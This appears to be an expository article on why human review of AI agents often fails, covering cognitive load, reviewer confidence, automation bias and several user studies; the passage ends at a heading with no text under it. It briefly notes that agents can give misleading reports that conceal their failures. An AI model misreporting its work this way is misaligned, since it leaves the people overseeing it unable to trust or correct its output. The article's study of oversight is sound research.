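# Cognitive Load and User Confidence as Limits on Human Oversight of AI Agents

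## What reviewing an AI agent asks of a person

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment service. Agents make mistakes, and can wrongly spend money, delete files or send messages that can't be recalled. Developers, employers and legislators therefore want a person to read what the agent proposes, allow or refuse its actions, and accept or reject its output. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats human oversight as a main safeguard for high-risk systems. Whether this oversight catches errors depends a good deal on what a person can remember, notice and work out in the time available.

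Suppose a traveller in Manchester asks an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon for under £200, leaving on Thursday and returning on Sunday, with room for a cabin suitcase. Before acting, the agent proposes a plan, or list of steps: search three booking sites, discard anything over budget, pick the cheapest flight, enter the traveller's details, pay, and file the confirmation. As it works, it shows the user a trace, which is a record of its reasoning, actions and screenshots.

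An oversight point is a moment when the system prompts a person to check, approve, correct or stop the agent. This booking could have four. Before the plan runs, the traveller can read the steps and notice that none covers luggage. Before the payment, the agent can stop at an approval prompt, which holds that one action until the traveller allows or refuses it. During execution, the traveller can watch the trace and interrupt. At the end, the traveller can accept or dispute the confirmation.

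Suppose the agent buys the cheapest fare, which covers only a small bag that fits under the seat. The payment goes through and the confirmation arrives. The unsuitable fare is a silent defect, an error that no failed test or warning reveals. The traveller will find out at the gate unless somebody reviews the booking properly.

### The parts of a review

Catching the luggage error requires six mental tasks. The division below is rough, since most of them need some memory and some attention, but it shows what each one relies on most.

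| Part of the review | In the flight booking | Draws mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the goal | Lisbon, Thursday to Sunday, under £200, a cabin suitcase | Working memory |
| Work out what the agent did | Which flight and fare it chose, and what it never looked at | Working memory; sustained attention too if the trace is long |
| Decide what could be wrong | Cheap fares often exclude luggage | Knowledge of the subject |
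| Find evidence | Open the airline's conditions for that fare | Sustained attention |
| Interpret the evidence | Compare the allowance with the suitcase | Working memory |
| Decide | Accept, correct or cancel | Working memory |

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. Sustained attention is the ability to keep looking for something over time, even when it rarely appears.

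A reviewer has to keep more in mind than the facts on the screen. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how operators of industrial plants keep a running picture of the process in their heads, made up of their predictions and past decisions rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Someone who has to act quickly without it has very little information to act on. A traveller who was answering email when the approval prompt appeared is in much the same position. TheTRAVELLER can see the fare and the total but does not know why the agent chose this flight over the others.

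A person overseeing an agent also has more to keep track of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an overseer must follow at each decision: the agent's goals, its multi-step plan, its current state, its earlier actions, and any unintended outcomes that might follow. This information arrives quickly, is dense, and is spread across several places. The work is a position paper that draws on other people's research and does not measure the load itself, but the list is easy to check against any long trace. The paper also points out that the person overseeing an agent is usually the person using it. Someone who uses an agent to book a flight, for example, has to review its work as well.

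Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. So when an agent writes in its trace that the fare meets all requirements, the reviewer needs to test that claim against evidence such as the airline's fare conditions.

A review can fail at any of these parts and still look complete from outside. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced silent defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, without deciding what in particular could be wrong. Others never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it. Similarly, a traveller who checks a booking's dates, name and price can still miss that the fare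 doesn't cover their bag.

### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the person has available, so it depends on the person as well as the task. A tired first-time flyer with two other windows open will find fare conditions harder to read than a rested travel agent will.

The usual way to measure load is to ask. NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that NASA researchers developed in the 1980s, has people rate a task they have just done on six scales:

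- mental demand: how much thinking, remembering and searching it took;
- physical demand: how much bodily activity it took;
- temporal demand: how rushed the pace felt;
- performance: how well the person thinks they did;
- effort: how hard they had to work to do that well;
- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt.

Physical demand rarely matters when the work is reading a screen. The performance scale records the reviewer's own opinion of how the review went, so someone who misses the luggage rule without realizing it will report a good performance. A low total does not mean that the oversight is well designed, because a reviewer who checks nothing can also have a low total. A high total can come from working hard to check the agent or from a confusing interface, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish between them.

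### Three meanings of confidence

People who set up oversight often want to know whether reviewers are "confident", and the word covers at least three different beliefs.

Trust in the agent is an expectation about its work in general, formed before any particular result appears. One of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described how it grows: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Reviewer confidence is how sure a person says they are that the specific plan, action or result they have just reviewed is correct. Belief in one's own ability to judge is about the reviewer, not the agent, and can change independently of the other two. Another interviewee felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they now generated everything with AI. Such a person may trust the agent more over time while trusting their own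 judgement of its code less.

These can all differ within a single booking. The traveller may trust the agent, feel uneasy about this flight because the price seems low, and doubt that they could make sense of the fare conditions. A survey item such as "How confident are you?" would measure some mixture of the three. Below, "confidence" means reviewer confidence unless otherwise stated.

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. If a reviewer says they are "90% sure" about each of 20 bookings and 14 are correct, the reviewer was right 70% of the time and overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration is useful, but it is weaker evidence of checking than it sounds. If an agent gets 95 of 100 bookings right and a reviewer accepts them all unread, saying "95% sure" each time, the reviewer is perfectly calibrated across the 100 bookings but has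 a catch rate (the share of errors they find) of zero.

Overreliance is accepting an agent's work when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called overreliance on automation "misuse" and linked it to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Under the definition used here, if two travellers both click "accept" without reading, only the one whose fare was wrong has over-relied. An organisation whose agent has been right all month therefore cannot tell from its results whether its reviewers are careful.

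### What research on earlier automation found

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, observed these difficulties decades before AI agents existed, mostly in cockpits and control rooms.

Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with examples from flight decks, and drew on other people's studies rather than running an experiment. The central irony is that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave that operator to monitor the machine and do the tasks they didn't know how to automate. The skills needed to step in fade without use, but when the operator has to step in, something unusual is probably happening, which takes more skill than normal. The most successful systems may need the most investment in operator training because they rarely need intervention.

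Bainbridge was equally doubtful that operators could monitor well. Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, she wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers who must tick a box for each step of an agent's trace may likewise do so without taking in the step.

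Her strongest claim was that if a computer was brought in because human judgement was not good enough, the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". This applies only partly to agents. The traveller knows better than any agent what they wanted from the trip, and can read a luggage allowance. The claim applies better when the agent works outside the reviewer's expertise, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in a language they barely know. The half-hour figure also applies only partly, because a trace is busier than the quiet displays in the vigilance experiments, though the errors in it may be just as rare.

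In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris experimentally tested Bainbridge's worry that a person outside the process loses track of its state. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from coded rules, and then had the system fail. Low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is going on and what it means, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was a shift from active to passive processing, because people who receive answers take in less than people who work them out. The extent of the loss depended heavily on how much control the person kept. Later work, including *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), explored keeping people involved through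 intermediate divisions of labour between operator and computer. With agents, the equivalent is to have users join in planning and execution, which takes effort of its own.

The experiment supports the narrow point that watching a task being done leaves a person less ready to take it over. It measured decision time after a breakdown that people knew about, so we can't infer from it how many errors a passive reviewer would miss when nothing signals a defect.

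In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed empirical studies of two problems in how people work with automated systems and decision aids, which researchers had mostly treated separately. Complacency is poor monitoring of automation that usually works. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a decision aid in place of one's own judgement. It leads to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the aid raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions do not prevent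 it.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links each problem to a kind of machine error. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice exposes complacency. An agent can make either error. It may say that the fare includes a suitcase when it does not, or it may not mention luggage at all.

Users of agents mostly resemble the operators in the 2010 review, who fail because too much is happening, rather than Bainbridge's operator, who fails because too little is. The people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described giving an agent a prompt and going off to do something else, or scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent ran. People use agents largely to free themselves for other things, so divided attention is a normal part of using one. The review did not cover agents, but its findings plausibly apply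 to them. If they do, a notice urging users to check carefully will do little. Approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention to approval prompts as they recur, adds to the problem.

### Why skipping a check can be reasonable

Checking an AI's work less closely is sometimes a sensible use of limited time and effort rather than a human weakness. People in the same interviews adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, and several said that low-priority work did not deserve a close look.

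A check is worth making when what it can be expected to save exceeds what it costs:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the error is present, *d* the probability that the check finds it if it is, *L* the loss avoided by finding it, and *c* the cost of checking. Suppose that reading the fare conditions takes three minutes, which the traveller values at £1, and that the airline charges £60 for an unpaid suitcase at the gate. If a careful reading reveals the problem nine times in ten, the check is worthwhile when the agent gets luggage wrong more often than about once in 54 bookings. If the agent errs less often than that, the traveller is right to skip the check. The quality of the check matters just as much. If a careless three-minute reading reveals the problem only one time in ten, the check is worthwhile only when the agent gets luggage wrong in more than one booking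 in six.

Some checks take as much work as the task itself. A person can confirm the return date of a flight in seconds, but confirming that no better flight existed means repeating the whole search, so the agent has saved them no work. Bainbridge cites a similar case, in which operators performed worse with computer aiding because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

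This calculation can go wrong, mostly toward too little checking. A check always takes time and effort up front, while its benefit is rare and often invisible. People have to estimate *p* from experience, which includes only the errors they noticed. Reviewers count every defect they miss as another success, so the agent seems more reliable than it is and the next check seems less worthwhile. It tends to take something external to correct this impression. One interviewee kept accepting an AI's output until it cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it". Dissanayake and colleagues could not say whether the extra care lasted.

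The loss from a missed error can also fall on someone other than the reviewer, so skipping a check may be sensible for the reviewer but bad for the organisation. An employee who checks a colleague's booking spends three minutes of their own time to save the colleague £60, and a clerk who approves hundreds of payments a week bears almost none of the cost when one goes to the wrong account.

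## What taking part in planning and execution costs the user

The effort a check takes is easy to estimate when the user only has to read one page of fare conditions, but harder when the user takes part in the whole task, first editing the plan and then approving each action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how this involvement affects users' workload, confidence and results.

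### How the experiment worked

He and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed answers from 248 of them. Each participant worked through six everyday tasks with an agent running on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent acted only in a simulation, so it moved no real money and booked no real flights.

The agent's plan either went ahead as written or was open to the participant's edits. Execution was either automatic or needed the participant's approval at each step. Combining these conditions gave four groups of 60 to 64 people: full automation, editing only, approval only, and both editing and approval.

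Participants who could edit saw the plan as a numbered list of steps and sub-steps. They could rewrite, add, delete, or split steps, and a button opened a description of every action the agent could take. Splitting mattered because the agent turned each main step into exactly one action. If a main step contained two, the agent would carry out one and drop the other. The tutorial explained this rule.

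During execution, participants in the approving groups could no longer change the plan, but they saw each action before it ran, with details such as the card number and the amount filled in. They could let it proceed, type feedback and get a new proposal, or override it by choosing an action from a list and filling in the details by hand. Once it had run, they could move on or have the agent try again.

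Most participants used these controls. Of the 121 who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and of the 124 who could approve actions, 114 changed at least one. They preferred doing things themselves to explaining what was wrong. They overrode the agent 445 times, and gave it feedback 91 times before an action and 163 times after one.

People in the automatic conditions also reviewed the agent's work, since they had to say whether they trusted the plan and the result. The experiment therefore compares people who could only judge the agent's work with people who could also change it.

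### The effect on cognitive load

Participants filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after finishing all six tasks. Involvement in planning significantly affected mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, and involvement in execution significantly affected performance and effort. He and colleagues report that both kinds of involvement raised the load. Their performance scale ran from "perfect" to "failure", so a higher score meant that participants thought they had done worse.

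Editing was mentally demanding probably because participants had to predict what the agent would do with each line. They could not see how a step would turn into an action, so they had to keep the request, the available actions and the one-action rule in mind at once. One wrote that planning was "really challenging, and I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

Approving actions takes less imagination than planning because the proposed action is on the screen, but users have to do more of it, and they see the agent's failures directly. When the agent had a fully correct plan but still got the wrong result, 48.5% of the failures happened because it could not produce a valid action. A user approving each step would have to fix these failures by hand, which may be why approvers thought they had done worse, though nobody has tested this explanation.

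Involvement also took time. He et al. had estimated half an hour for the study, and they paid the group that both edited and approved for an extra ten minutes. That is a little under two minutes more for each of the six tasks, which is long for a simple task such as setting an alarm.

Participants rated their load only once, at the end, so the scores can't show which tasks were hard. Flawed plans may have taken more work to review than correct ones, or the effort may have fallen as people got used to the controls.

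### The effect on confidence

For each task, participants also rated their confidence in planning and in execution on a five-point scale from "unconfident" to "confident". Confidence was highest under full automation at both stages. People who could edit plans were significantly less confident about planning than people in the fully automated group, and people who approved actions were significantly less confident about execution.

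It is not entirely clear what users were less confident about, because He and colleagues give the scale but not the wording of the question. Their introduction describes a fall in users' confidence "in their decisions", which sounds like belief in one's own judgement. Elsewhere they write about confidence in the planning and execution stages, which is closer to reviewer confidence. A user who has just rewritten three steps and gives a 3 out of 5 might doubt the agent's plan, their own edits, or both. The researchers have released the study's code, data and interfaces, which may include the question's wording. For now, the score is best treated as a mixture of the two beliefs.

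People tended to be less confident in planning when they thought the task was riskier (rank correlation −0.53), but their confidence was only weakly related to the actual quality of the plan (0.14). A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently two scores rise and fall together. So the confidence score reflected people's unease much more than the plan's quality.

### What the involvement gained

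The table shows execution accuracy, the share of participants whose task ended with the correct result. He and colleagues allowed harmless extra actions, such as an additional flight search.

| Task | Flaw | Full automation | Approving only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Buy euros, then sell dollars | Plan puts both transactions in one step | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2. Pay off a credit card | Plan has no step to look up the full card number | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
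| 3. Book a TV repair | Plan ends with an unnecessary step | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 4. Set and change alarms | None | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5. Book flights to Amsterdam and back | None | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 6. Plan a week in Japan | Plan is correct, but the agent tends to pick an unsuitable itinerary | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

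The groups' averages do not differ significantly. The group that did the most work had the highest average, only two percentage points above the group that did none. The results for individual tasks are more informative, because involvement helped on some and hurt on others.

On the currency task, only editing could help. Participants who approved actions one by one had no way to add the missing second transaction, even if they noticed that it never came up. Editing raised accuracy from zero to 0.10 and 0.13, which is a significant improvement but represents only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit.

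On the alarm task, where the plan was correct, editing lowered accuracy from 0.95 to 0.75 when execution was automatic, and from 0.89 to 0.82 when participants also approved the actions. The edits themselves seem to be responsible, because accuracy in the editing-only group was 0.94 when He and colleagues excluded cases where a participant had made the plan worse. Editing also lowered the average quality of the correct plans for the flights and the Japan trip, and even of the flawed plan for the TV repair.

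The rule given earlier for when a check is worthwhile left this danger out, because reading a luggage allowance can't make a booking worse. Editing can. If *h* is the probability that a user spoils correct work, letting the user edit is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *h* × *L*

Here *d* has to cover both finding and fixing the error, and *L* is the loss from a wrong result, whoever caused it. In the editing-only group, *d* was about 0.10 on the currency task and *h* was about 0.20 on the alarm task. With those values, editing would be worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of the agent's plans were flawed, even without counting the user's time. Two tasks are far too few to give general values for *d* and *h*, but the calculation shows that editing becomes harder to justify as an agent's plans improve, unless users also get better at leaving correct plans alone.

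In the experiment, approving each action helped most with the trip to Japan. The agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, and participants could correct it if they compared the two. Accuracy rose from 0.06 to 0.23 without editing and from 0.03 to 0.22 with editing. But more than three-quarters of the people who approved each action still ended up with the wrong trip.

### Whether people judged the agent better

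At each stage, He and colleagues also asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they trusted the plan, or the execution, to give a correct outcome. They counted an answer about a plan as "calibrated trust" if the participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. This measure is simpler than calibration as defined earlier, because it counts only how often people were right and ignores how sure they were.

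The average score for plans was 0.50 or 0.51 in every group. Three of the six original plans were flawed, so a participant who trusted all six without reading them would score exactly 0.50. The results for individual tasks suggest that many participants did nearly that. In the fully automated group, an average of 87% trusted the three correct plans and 86% trusted the three flawed ones. Being able to edit the plans made little difference. On the TV repair task, for example, at most 10% of any group gave a calibrated answer.

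In the data from He and colleagues, people mostly trusted the plausible plans, including the flawed ones, and the paper discusses this as overreliance. Some later papers report the reverse. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), a study of how people divide work with an agent, takes the result to mean that trust diminishes easily when a plan is only superficially plausible. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, reports that users can easily mistrust agents whose plausible plans contain subtle errors. The confusion probably comes from the original paper's abstract, which says that users "easily mistrust" agents with plausible plans.

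The plan score has a weakness, because participants were asked about the outcome but their answers were scored against the quality of the plan. On the credit card task, 78% of people under full automation got the correct result from a plan that counted as flawed, so participants who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome but were marked wrong. On the Japan task, a participant could trust the plan, get the wrong trip and be marked right.

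The corresponding score for execution avoids this problem because it compares people's answers with the actual result. It also differed little between the groups, with averages between 0.64 and 0.66. On the currency task, 52% of people under full automation trusted a result that was missing a transaction, as did 56% of those who had approved the actions but could not edit the plan.

### Two readings of the drop in confidence

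The drop in confidence may have been healthy doubt. Working on a plan may show people how many ways it can go wrong, and since the agent failed at about half of the tasks, they had good reason to be less sure. Alternatively, the tiring, awkward work may have discouraged people, leaving them less sure of everything but no better at telling good work from bad.

Calibrated trust did not rise at either stage. It should have risen if the doubt was useful, because people would have become more suspicious of the flawed plans than of the correct ones. On the alarm task, the people who could edit scored significantly worse, probably because some of them kept trusting plans they had just spoiled.

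Other results also fit discouragement better. Editing raised frustration. Involvement had no significant effect on general trust in the agent, which He and colleagues measured with a separate questionnaire at the end. If participants had learned that the agent was unreliable, they would presumably have trusted it less. Participants who sensed more risk also tended to be less confident, but their sense of risk had zero correlation with how well they judged the results.

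This evidence isn't conclusive, though, partly because the trust question allowed only "yes" or "no". A participant could go from very confident to fairly confident, for good reasons, and still answer "yes". People who edited plans also had reason to be less sure of them, since their edits slightly lowered the average quality. And a general loss of confidence can improve calibration in the ordinary sense. Someone who is 95% sure of every result when half are wrong would be closer to the truth at 70%, but they still wouldn't know which results to reject, so their catch rate would not improve.

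The experiment also changed several things at once. People who edited the plan spent more effort than people who only judged it, had more controls to learn, probably felt more responsible for the outcome, and could make mistakes of their own. Any of these differences could lower confidence. A group that studied the plan for just as long but could not change it would help separate them. Measuring each group's confidence separately for correct and flawed plans would also help. The paper reports how confidence relates to plan quality only for all groups together, but the released data may allow this breakdown. If editors lost confidence mainly in the flawed plans, healthy doubt would be a much more plausible explanation.

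The evidence so far suggests that people who took part in planning and execution became less confident without judging better. An organisation should therefore not treat a reviewer's hesitation as proof of careful checking. It should not be reassured by high confidence either, since the programmers described earlier felt highly confident while missing silent defects.

### How far the results apply to newer agents

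GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old. Agents built on current models should fail to produce a valid action much less often, so people who approve their actions may have less to repair and a lighter cognitive load. But better agents also produce correct plans more often, and those are the plans that users' edits made worse. The remaining flaws may also be harder to spot.

Some of the flaws were specific to this software. A plan to buy euros and then sell dollars looks fine to an ordinary reader, but it failed because the agent could carry out only one action per step. Participants who missed this had forgotten or misunderstood a rule from the tutorial, and they might do better at spotting an error that concerned their own wishes. The Japan trip comes closer to that, since anyone could compare the itinerary with the request, but the trip was not the participants' own.

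The stakes were low too. Participants earned an extra five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, and the $12,000 leaving a savings account was not real money. With their own money, they might have checked more carefully and found the task more tiring. Finally, He and colleagues chose their sample size to detect moderate effects, so they could have missed a small improvement in judgement.

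More recent experiments have varied what users contribute but focused on different outcomes. *CogInstrument* (2026) describes a planning tool that has users work directly with the structure of the reasoning behind a plan. It demanded more mental effort than the comparison system, but people felt more in control. Their median rating for control over how the tool captured their reasoning was 6, against 4 for the other system. Extra effort therefore need not discourage people if they feel they gain something from it. However, people who feel in control may still miss errors, and most participants in the currency task failed to make good use of the real control they had.

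*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 people that varied how much an agent could do on its own when communicating with others on the user's behalf. It measured privacy concerns, trust and willingness to use the agent. These affect whether people will adopt an agent, but they are weak evidence of whether users would notice its mistakes.

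### Being told is different from being asked

Not all contact with a working agent adds to the user's load. In *What Are You Doing?*, Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) studied an in-car voice assistant that kept people informed without asking them to decide anything. The 45 participants, recruited from an automotive company, sat in a full-size mock-up of a car. Each made eight requests, half of them while using mouse clicks to keep a simulated car in its lane.

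In one version, the assistant acknowledged the request, then stayed silent until it had a full answer. In the other, it announced its planned steps and interim results, aloud and on a screen, about every five seconds. For example, when asked to navigate to a contact whose address was in an email, it reported that it had found the contact, then the address, then that the battery would run low, and then that it had found a charging stop. The longest request took 45 seconds.

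The updates reduced the load, although Kirmayr and colleagues had expected them to increase it. The researchers measured mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, the same three scales that involvement in planning affected in the earlier experiment. The reduction was small, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the within-person differences (*d*<sub>z</sub> = −0.26). If those differences followed a normal distribution, about six people in ten would have found the updates less demanding and four in ten would have found them more demanding. The updates also raised trust (*d*<sub>z</sub> = 0.38) and made the assistant seem much faster (*d*<sub>z</sub> = 1.01), although both versions finished at the same time.

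The load may have been lighter because people did not have to wonder whether the assistant was still working, and because they received the information in small pieces instead of one long message at the end. Neither reason would apply to an approval prompt, which stops the work until the person decides.

The participants had no errors to look for, though. The assistant followed a fixed script, and Kirmayr and colleagues told people that the study was about how it delivered feedback, not how well it performed. The updates made people trust the assistant more, but the experiment can't show whether updates would also have helped them notice a mistake, such as navigating to the wrong address. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would want detailed updates at first and fewer as the assistant proved reliable, with the detail returning for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests.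 For routine requests, this would remove information just as people were becoming complacent, and an assistant that misunderstood a request might fail to classify it as one that needs detailed updates.

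## Measuring whether a reviewer is really checking

To measure how well people check an agent's work, a study needs errors for them to find and someone who knows where those errors are. The in-car experiment had no errors to find, but the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues met both requirements. They also recorded what participants did and how well participants thought they had done, so we can see which of these is a good guide to the errors people catch.

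### Three measures of oversight

Each of the 36 participants did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each task, they had a coding agent write one function, such as one that adds up a member's charges. In every round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third. The order varied between participants.

Before handing in a function, participants had to run automatic checks and get a pass. The checks caught the visible failures, which a comment explained, but not the silent defects. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality, so participants had reason to look further even after a pass.

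Dissanayake and colleagues distinguished three kinds of oversight:

- perceived oversight: how carefully and successfully people thought they had evaluated the agent's work, from two ratings out of 5 after each task, one for confidence that the solution met every requirement and one for how thoroughly they had checked;
- behavioural oversight: what people visibly did to check, such as reading the code, reopening the task description, running the function on their own examples or questioning the agent;
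- effective oversight: whether they found and fixed the planted defect.

Most organisations can easily collect the first two. Only effective oversight shows whether the review worked, and measuring it requires knowing the right answer.

### Where the checking broke down

One participant's last task produced no usable result, which left 71 silent-defect cases. The table follows them from the agent's faulty code to a working fix.

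| Stage reached | Cases | What happened in the others |
|---|---|---|
| The agent delivered a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant made a check beyond the required one | 65 | 6 relied on the required checks alone |
| The check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only generic checks; 2 fixed the defect by another route |
| The check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 looked into a plausible but different problem |
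| The participant recognised the defect from the evidence | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 4 recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it |

Including the two that participants fixed another way, at least one by reading and editing the code directly, the total is 28 of 71, or 39%.

The billing task shows why a generic check fails. The function was supposed to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds too. If a member pays £40 for a class and is refunded, the total should be zero, but this function returns £40. Rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its code would not necessarily reveal the problem. Even a test with a cancelled charge would pass, because the function handled cancellations correctly. To expose the defect by testing, a participant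 had to think of trying a refund.

Billing was the easiest of the six tasks, and 9 of 12 people fixed its defect. Only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes into one because the agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than".

Of the 43 failures, 29 happened before the participant had examined any specific way in which the function might be wrong. In 23 of those 29, the participant did make an extra check, so a log of their activity would have made them look conscientious. After seeing their first-round results, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36, while the share of cases with an extra check barely changed (about 92% in the first round and 91% in the second). They became better at recognising defects, and their checks seem to have been better aimed, although the improvement in aim was not statistically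 significant.

Counting checks would therefore have missed most of the improvement. An approval rate has a similar weakness, because it doesn't measure whether people's decisions were right.

### Confidence is a poor guide

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. An organisation that rechecked work only when reviewers rated their confidence at 3 or lower would have rechecked nine of those 43.

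Participants' average confidence was slightly higher when they succeeded than when they failed (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second). These differences are too small to help anyone decide which results to recheck. Participants caught more after learning their first-round results, but their calibration did not noticeably improve.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a narrower task and more people. An assertion is a line of code that checks that a condition is true, such as "the returned list is sorted", and raises an error if it is false. Each of 86 Python programmers judged up to ten assertions written by a language model, deciding whether each correctly described what a function returned.

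The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Because they rejected only about 26% of the correct assertions, they did better than chance at telling correct from incorrect, but only modestly. Their average confidence stayed at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was correct or not and whether they had judged it correctly or not.

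The largest gap came from a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. 92% of the programmers who saw the correct assertion accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The incorrect assertion looked plausible and failed only for certain inputs, such as a first list that contained a shared element twice. As with the billing refund, a reviewer had to think of such an input to catch the error.

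Explanations in plain English did not improve the programmers' accuracy. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, people judged less accurately than with an exact explanation, but more confidently than with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99). *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) suggests a reason for effects like this. Information that is easy to process tends to make people more confident, and more confident people put less effort into thinking further. AI output is usually easy to read whether or not it is correct.

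Confidence also partly reflects how much people trusted AI before they started. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals half an hour with an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out. Without intervention, the agent tended to invent this missing information from the same columns it then used to make predictions, which produces high but meaningless accuracy. Of the 15 submissions that contained a trained model, 11 had this flaw. People who trusted AI more beforehand were much more confident in their final output (rank correlation 0.68), but graders did not find their work more complete or more valid. The sample was small and came from one company, and Ma and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses for larger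 studies.

Low confidence isn't a reliable sign of careful checking either. In the experiment with editable plans, people who took part in the work became less confident but were no better at judging it.

An organisation also cannot safely assume that its experienced reviewers know when they are right. Dissanayake and colleagues found that self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but the beginners' confidence was not lower to match. These groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience predicted accuracy.

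### What surveys of checking can and cannot establish

The largest study of confidence among these relied on self-reports. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically during each one. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate its output.

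Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the tasks (59%). Lee and colleagues used a regression model to relate these reports to each kind of confidence, controlling for task type and several participant characteristics. The odds of reporting critical thinking were about 50% lower for each extra point of confidence in the AI (coefficient −0.69), about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in doing the task oneself (0.26), and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output (0.31). General trust in generative AI was not significantly associated with reported critical thinking once the model included these ratings.

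Confidence in the AI is trust in the agent for one kind of task, and the other two ratings are beliefs about one's own ability. None of the three is reviewer confidence. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) concludes from the survey that the effect of confidence depends on what the person is confident in. A single general question about confidence would not show this difference.

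The survey is limited because Lee and colleagues did not see the AI's output and could not tell whether anyone had missed an error in it. People who feel capable may check more, or they may just be more willing to describe what they do as critical thinking. Honest self-reports can also mislead. In the programming experiment, the person could truthfully have said "I checked it" in 65 of 71 cases, but the defect survived in more than half of those. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for the same caution. It surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said that they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other sources online.

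Surveys are more useful for learning why people do not check. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 44 people mentioned a lack of time, 58 had difficulty inspecting the output (for example, because they didn't know the subject well enough), and 11 said checking was not part of their job. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and didn't "have much room to ponder over the result". Employers can act on reasons like these, which a test of how many errors people catch would not reveal.

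### Signs that tracked success better

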